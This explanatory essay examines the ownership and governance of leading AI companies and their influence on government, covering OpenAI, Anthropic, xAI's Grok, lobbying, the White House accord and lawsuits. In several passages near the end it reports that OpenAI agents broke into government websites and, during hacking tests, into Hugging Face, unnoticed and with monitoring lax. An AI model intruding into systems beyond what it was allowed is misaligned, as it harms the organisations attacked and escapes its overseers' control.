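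Investors often accept founder control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may therefore suit investors, but these returns do not measure its effect on anyone else.

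### Founders who feared one person's control

Some of these founders feared from the start that AGI would belong to one company or one person. In *Supremacy*, Parmy Olson describes how Hassabis tried to protect DeepMind from Google. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. The board met once, at SpaceX in 2015, and never became a real check. DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

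Sam Altman's early plans for OpenAI were also meant to keep AGI out of one company's hands. Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman told Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first. In June he proposed that a five-person governing board, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. He added that whoever ran the laboratory probably shouldn't sit on the board. Altman is now OpenAI's chief executive and one of its directors.

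By 2017 OpenAI's founders had agreed that they needed far more money than donors would give, so they discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. OpenAI later said that he had also asked for a majority of the shares.

On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. He argued that it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Sutskever also told Altman that he and Brockman did not fully trust his judgement and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he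 had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

Olson attributes what followed to money. Both Hassabis and Altman needed computing power that only a very large company could provide, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The emails suggest a second explanation, that each founder worried more about someone else's control than about his own. The reasoning behind the race between states is similar, since each state wants to win partly because it fears a rival's victory. The emails are incomplete evidence, though, because Musk and OpenAI each published the ones that helped their side.

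### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued it in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking the terms of a charity and enriching themselves by turning it into a business. The case reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit was three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

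The verdict left the main dispute unresolved, because the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. In practice, the verdict means that a donor who thinks a nonprofit AI developer has abandoned its mission has to sue quickly. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, have mattered more in OpenAI's case.

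### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the strongest legal powers of any in the industry. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. The only reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

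Investors and staff could not overrule this decision, but they could make it pointless by moving OpenAI's staff to Microsoft. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. The offer was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept it. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter too. Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

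By Weber's definition, the board had authority but little power. Altman had no special shares, but he got the outcome he wanted because people OpenAI could not replace were willing to leave with him. This leverage depends on AI companies needing researchers. If AI takes over their work, as Aschenbrenner expects, staff could no longer use the threat of leaving to rescue a chief executive from the board or to restrain one.

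Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows little about what would happen if a board acted against an obvious danger. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The directors gave staff no such details at the time. More staff might have supported them if they had explained their decision or shown that a model was about to cause serious harm.

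Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think there is a more basic problem with directors whose job is to protect a mission against investors. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes their paper, which found only three for-profit businesses that had ever had such directors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave that company the rights permanently.

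Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and many of the people most worried about safety left. A board can hardly make a credible threat to use a power if everyone expects the attempt to fail. But three businesses are a small sample, and selling ice cream has little in common with deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

### What OpenAI changed

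In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Under a written agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also set conditions, one of which requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety.

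These legal protections are stronger than those the company first offered. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, notes that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit handing out grants with little control over the business. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she thinks they would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

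Altman or someone he designates still makes the day-to day decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses it and recommends safeguards. The committee has to notice a problem and step in. Its members would face the same threat as the directors of 2023, since a delay could cost investors billions and send staff to a competitor. Fried doubts that the new directors are any more constrained than the old ones, and he expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if its structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

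### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before the crisis and designed their own company's structure. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status helps directors defend a costly safety decision against investors who object. It protects the public less, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

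The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, which pays no dividend but lets its trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the five trustee seats was empty in October 2026.

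The founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that the seven founders decide by majority, so any four can control the share. If no majority agrees, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Giving it away will not reduce their votes. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, and the founders can end the arrangement ten years after the offering.

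On paper, directors whom the trust has chosen could dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three. Several details make this less likely:

- **An empty seat.** Just before the share offering, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the chief executive could break ties under the rules then in force. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote.
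- **A vote by employees.** One of the trust's four directors has a special status. If the trust appoints this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Since the trust's majority is only four to three, a dispute over this seat could decide whether it has a majority at all.
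- **A narrow role.** Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains. They choose directors and give advice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to consult the board before they release a dangerous model.

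The employee vote gives staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. It could protect the mission if employees care about safety more than the committee does, but employees who own shares may instead side with whoever promises growth. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. This fits its membership, since none of the four current trustees made their name in AI research.

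Critics disagree about whether shareholders should be able to abolish the trust. According to 凤凰网, 85% of ordinary shareholders can vote to end it after the founders' control lapses. In June 2026, before the company published its prospectus, Fried called the investors' power to end the trust a "kill switch" and the design's best feature, because trustees who know they can lose their position will avoid reckless decisions. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treated the same power as the main weakness, because trustees who cannot defy shareholders may be unable to put safety first. The 85% threshold favours the trustees, since holders of just over 15% could block a vote to end the trust. The trust's governing agreement was not public in early October 2026, and nobody has yet seen the trust oppose the founders on anything important.

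### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that such AI might escape human control and leave power in few hands. They call the company "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to gather power in the name of the greater good. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

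The signatories rarely agree about AI. Three of them take different sides in *The AI Doc*: Connor Leahy fears human extinction, Tristan Harris wants a middle path, and Guillaume Verdon wants faster progress. The economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also signed. Some signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it. These interests do not explain why so many mathematicians and philosophers also signed.

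Much of the factual case is sound. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Mowshowitz also finds in the prospectus that Anthropic's plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The charge about lobbying is more debatable. Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 in 2024, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed another Californian safety law in 2025.

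Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. In its prospectus, quoted by Wise, it also describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The first argument could be right if Anthropic's presence makes other companies more careful, but it fails if that presence mainly makes them hurry. The training delay that Amodei announced twelve days after the statement shows some willingness to accept a disadvantage alone, even if the delay makes little difference to the race.

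The argument about stewardship is harder to defend, because Musk made nearly the same case for himself in 2017. Sutskever replied that a good structure should not depend on one person choosing to behave well. Anthropic's structure meets that objection better than Musk's proposal did, since four founders have to agree and a separate trust elects most of the board. The public still has to trust a small group it did not choose.

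### Whether an owner can decide what a model says

An owner can change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give the model before a user's question. One employee can rewrite the prompt in minutes. The best-documented examples involve Grok, Musk's chatbot, which answers questions on his social network X.

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin, then at xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and xAI reversed it. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk, who grew up there, had often promoted similar claims. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt but did not name who made it. It promised to publish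 Grok's prompts, add checks on changes and monitor the answers around the clock.

Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July, a few days after Musk announced that xAI had improved it. xAI apologised and said that outdated code had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X for 16 hours. The code included instructions to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people. That month users also noticed that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what its maker might think. xAI then changed the instructions.

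Each incident alone could be a mistake, and xAI corrected all of them. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), by Stuart Thompson and colleagues at the New York Times, provides better evidence of deliberate influence. They put political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. When Grok answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, its answer was low birth rates, a concern Musk often raises.

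Such changes can affect what people think. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Republicans and Democrats discuss political questions with a chatbot. Some used a neutral model, and others used one the researchers had instructed to lean left or right. People who used a biased model shifted their opinions in the direction of the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their party. The researchers measured opinions right after short conversations, so the effect might fade, but many people talk to chatbots every day.

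Grok also shows the limits of an owner's influence. Users spotted the crude changes within hours, and anyone who disliked Grok could switch to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Other owners also shape their models' answers, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, which outsiders can compare with what the models do. A subtle bias from training, or a secret loyalty to one person, would be much harder to find than a sentence in a prompt.

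### Whether a few men matter so much

One criticism of the story about billionaires is that it overrates individuals and underrates markets and states. Zuckerberg's votes let him spend more than $70 billion on virtual reality over the objections of some shareholders, but he could not make the public want it. Altman's influence over his staff did not stop OpenAI's revenue from flattening in the autumn of 2026. If Altman or Amodei resigned, their successors would face the same competitors, suppliers and investors, and would probably make many of the same choices.

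Governments can overrule owners more directly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, then one of China's richest men, criticised the country's financial regulators. Days later they stopped his company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history. He gave up control of Ant in 2023. An American president has less freedom to do this, but two state attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring that its investors had to accept.

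This criticism is more convincing about the industry's general direction than about particular decisions. Competition gives every company a reason to build better models, but it did not determine what Musk wanted Grok to say about birth rates. Companies can also still choose which safety tests to run and whether to wait six weeks. Those choices would matter more if one company gained a long lead, because markets restrain an owner only while customers can switch to a competitor.

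James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture at University College Cork, makes a different criticism in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He argues that talk of godlike machines is itself a source of power. If superintelligence is inevitable and could save or destroy humanity, the people building it seem to be the only ones qualified to manage it. Questions that voters could settle now, such as how employers use software to monitor workers, look trivial by comparison. On this view, popular accounts meant to criticise the standing of Altman and Musk strengthen it by portraying the two men as deciding humanity's fate.

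The companies' behaviour fits part of this argument. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News asked what they had to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). But many people who give the same warnings have no company to promote, and some want to shut the companies down. Several of them signed the statement on Anthropic.

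There is also evidence against the idea that fear of superintelligence distracts people from present problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The study measured the concerns of ordinary readers, so politicians with little time might still neglect one set of problems for the other.

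O'Sullivan's claim about the founders' standing is harder to test. Trump invited AI executives to the White House on 29 September 2026, and a photograph in Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei, who often warns of catastrophe, beside Zuckerberg, who seldom does. The size of their companies could explain both invitations.

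## How AI companies and their owners influence government

An oligarchy is a government in which a few rich people make the important decisions. Writers on the left and right make the oligarchy argument, that the people who control the leading AI companies can use their wealth to gain power over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. These writers disagree about which party the companies favour and what voters should do about it.

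### The argument from left and right

In *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) argues that concentrated wealth threatens a country's democracy and corrupts its foreign relations. He begins with the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, where Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis sat on either side of President Trump and Dario Amodei sat beside President Macron of France. Senator Chris Murphy called it a "nightmare scene". The seating is evidence that the AI executives had access to these leaders, but it doesn't show whether they influenced any decisions.

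Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, compares the owners of AI with the American railway barons. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of its output each year. It spent 2.24% a year on railways between 1870 and 1890. A few industrialists grew so rich in that period that they could fix prices and bribe politicians to ignore it, and the reforms that weakened them took decades. Zuckerman adds that railway companies could make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to put a station. He thinks AI companies will have a similar hidden influence over people's choices once most people use AI to find information.

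The railway companies depended on Congress more than AI companies do. In 1862 and 1864, Congress gave two of them land and bonds to build a line across the continent. The historian Richard White called the laws that did this "the worst acts that money can buy", a description he discussed with the journalist Derek Thompson. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and look to government mainly for permits, electricity, contracts and freedom from rules. They therefore have less to gain from a friendly Congress than the railways did, though still a great deal.

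From the right, the columnist Joel Kotkin argues in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) that technology companies are already more powerful than any state except China. He compares their owners to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215. As evidence, he says Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. This compares each company's market value with a country's annual output. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, less than a tenth of Italy's annual output.

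Kotkin also rejects the common view that the industry is allied with the right. By the summer of 2026, employees of leading AI companies had given about $2 million to Democrats, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. A former business lobbyist told him that chief executives go along with this because they "fear their employees". But a few owners and companies have given far more than $2 million to their own campaign groups.

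In *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues more generally that new technology keeps creating market power, that competition does not remove it, and that this power leads to political inequality. If he is right, political inequality can persist even as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking each other, because whichever company is ahead can use its profits in politics. Kurz wants governments to reduce the power to exclude competitors, encourage technology that supports workers, and share the gains from growth more evenly.

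The best-known statistical support for such views is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It compared opinion surveys with what the US government did about 1,779 proposed policies between 1981 and 2002. Policy tended to follow the wishes of rich people and business groups, and once those were accounted for, the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference. But *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, re-examined the data and found that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, a much smaller advantage than they would have in an oligarchy.

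Oligarchy is not necessarily permanent either. Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra (2026), in *How to Contain the Oligarchs*, point out that democracies from ancient Greece to New Deal America found ways to contain very rich people.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These are small amounts for such companies. Meta planned to spend an average of more than $26 million every two hours on data centres and equipment in 2026.

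Far more money goes into super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched one, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It had raised more than $100 million by spring 2026, according to Transformer. It supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and, like much of the industry, argues that regulation would help China. Meta has set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere.

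Other industry money supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules. The industry is therefore divided on regulation, and some of its campaign spending cancels out.

Leading the Future resembles Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost, although she might have lost anyway. Such campaigns can also affect politicians they never target, who may avoid annoying an industry that could spend $10 million against them. This influence is very hard to measure because it leaves no record of spending.

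Companies and executives also gave directly to Trump, whose inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million, as did Altman from his own money. The six companies together gave about 2.5% of the total, so Trump probably did not need their money. *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again* (Knox, 2026) recounts that Trump repeatedly attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in his first term and accused the company of paying too little tax, and that Bezos praised Trump's victory right after the November 2024 election and visited him in Florida that December. Amazon's gift may have bought influence, but it may equally show that Bezos, one of the world's richest men, was afraid of Trump.

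### People who move between the industry and government

Several of Trump's officials came from technology investing. David Sacks, his first AI adviser, had worked with the investor Peter Thiel at PayPal and had investments in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance once worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

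People who worried about AI risk had similar connections to the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded research organisations that shaped the administration's policy. It also paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation has close links with Anthropic, and one of the foundation's founders joined the company's staff in 2025.

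In both cases the officials wanted the same things as their former colleagues. This could mean that an industry or a foundation had captured part of the government, or that each president chose people he already agreed with. Governments also need officials who understand AI, and most people who do have worked for AI companies or for organisations that study them. Investments are a more serious problem than previous jobs, because an official may still gain or lose money from a decision.

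### What governments need from the companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, which uses AI to direct people to federal services. As an agency builds more of its work around one company's model, switching to another becomes harder and more expensive.

Governments also depend on AI companies for information about AI incidents they may need to respond to. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the commission that regulates American capital markets. Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the intrusions, which were found by researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). In August OpenAI learned that another of its agents had broken into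 the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, two weeks into a series of such revelations, Trump had lunch at the White House with about 20 technology executives and investors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord is not limited to AI that far exceeds human ability. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

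The accord is one page long and asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In Görgen's account, each company should:

- control its models during training;
- appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions;
- hire an outside auditor;
- have an independent committee receive the auditor's reports.

Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee is the company's own board. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, also traces the idea to that dinner, citing one unnamed source. If the reports are correct, Zuckerberg wrote an agreement under which an auditor of Meta would answer to directors he can replace,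 since he holds most of the votes.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that breaks its promises. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" without saying what they would be. The promises might still matter in court, since American law forbids companies to deceive customers or investors about what they do. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering whether to make the accord binding.

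Amodei told reporters that the voluntary agreement was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei had dined alone with Trump two days earlier, and the day before the lunch he had given the Senate's majority leader suggestions for a law on catastrophic risks. He had as much access as anyone, but a competitor had reportedly written the agreement.

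The government added details on 3 December, saying that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will learn much less about whether the auditor found anything wrong unless the companies publish the reports.

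### What the industry wanted and what it got

Political spending does not by itself show influence. If a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each already have a 90% chance of winning, 18 can be expected to win without its help. Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, credits technology billionaires with securing tax cuts, subsidies for data centres and favourable trade policies, but adds that their success owes much to Trump largely sharing their agenda. To that extent, they might have got the same policies without spending any money.

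Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that companies would donate far more if donations bought policies worth billions. Donations do seem to buy meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in an experiment with 191 congressional offices, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A campaign group asked each office for a meeting with local supporters and, in a random selection of the requests, revealed that the supporters were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

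A better test of influence is to compare what companies asked for with what happened. The table covers goals that much of the industry shared, though Anthropic opposed some of them.

| What much of the industry wanted | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| No Californian law requiring safety tests (2024) | The governor vetoed SB 1047 | One governor |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 | Congress |
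| Little government testing before release (2026) | Tests are voluntary and last up to 30 days, not 90 | The president |
| Self-regulation (2026) | The accord has no penalties | The president |
| Victories for friendly candidates (2026) | The industry's campaign groups did poorly | Voters |
| Local approval of data centres (2026) | Voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 measures | Voters |

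The industry did well when one person made the decision and badly when many people did. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the president may simply have agreed with the companies in both of his decisions. But the pattern makes sense, because a company can win over one official in private more easily than a Senate majority or a town.

AI companies complain that 50 different sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, and want a federal law to override them. The Senate refused in July 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and California and New York both passed safety laws for the largest developers in 2025. The White House then proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. According to AGORA's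 *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it was still a proposal in July 2026.

Trump's final order on testing AI models before release was weaker than an earlier draft, though the companies still got less than they wanted. The draft, which Politico published on 22 May 2026, would have given the government 90 days to examine the most advanced models before the public could use them. Trump postponed the signing. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, says Trump did so after objections from the industry, including from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Newsday reports that Trump was concerned about losing America's technological edge, which is also the companies' usual argument. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days for the examination and makes participation voluntary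 for developers.

Even the weaker order moved policy away from what many companies preferred. Early in 2025 Trump had told officials to end his predecessor's rules on advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more cautious approach. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict this approach is, because the government kept the details of the testing confidential. In September a group of campaigners asked Trump to publish those details in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

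### The 2026 elections and the votes on data centres

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. But a group's success depended partly on how many Democrats it had backed, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of its money.

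Strong AI legislation became much more likely, though Trump could still veto it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* asks whether Democrats will challenge the industry or offer voters a more appealing version of the same plans. The staff donations that Kotkin describes give Democrats some reason to offer the more appealing version.

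The votes on data centres were clearer. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict construction in ten states, and that voters took the restrictive side in nearly all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Such measures usually appear where opposition is already strong, so they overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally. A few thousand local voters can block a project worth billions of dollars, although the company can then build elsewhere.

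### When governments overrule companies

In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic, a leading AI company, for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human control. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that might serve a foreign enemy. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

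Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label. The government could cut off Anthropic because competitors were ready to replace it. But Trump gave agencies six months to switch, which suggests that some had come to rely on Claude. The punishment did not cripple Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing rapidly.

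The case is strong evidence against Kotkin's claim that politicians answer to the technology companies. It is less reassuring about concentration of power in general, because a company was trying to limit what the state could do with AI, and the state used its size as a customer to push back.

States can also take AI companies to court. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Important evidence could come from a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests, and that managers told them the tests had to keep up with the release schedule.

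The lawsuit may take years, and OpenAI has so much cash that even a large fine might not change its behaviour. A court order requiring the company to monitor its tests differently would restrict it more. But the case shows that a state can act without the president's approval, which is one reason the fight over state laws matters.

### Whether safety rules are regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit. This idea underlies the charge of "regulatory capture" that Sacks made against Amodei's proposals for pacing AI. A rule can help large companies because much of the cost of following it is the same for companies of any size. Paperwork and testing that cost $10 million a year would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's $67 billion annual revenue, but half of a start-up's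 $20 million.

Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's 2025 safety law covers only developers who train models with enormous amounts of compute, and reserves its strictest duties for those with revenue above $500 million. Amodei's proposals would also apply only to the leading companies. Such rules cost a small start-up nothing, though they could slow a large newcomer just as it was catching up.

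If safety laws mainly protected the leading AI companies, all of them should want such laws, but Meta and OpenAI's Brockman have paid for campaigns on the other side. Anthropic may expect to find the rules easier to follow than its competitors do, since it has built its reputation on safety, but a company can profit from a rule that is also good for the public. Amodei says he supports the rules because AI might cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic repeated that warning in its prospectus, where false statements can lead to lawsuits. Critics such as Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz also have an interest, because they invest in AI companies that would have to obey the rules.

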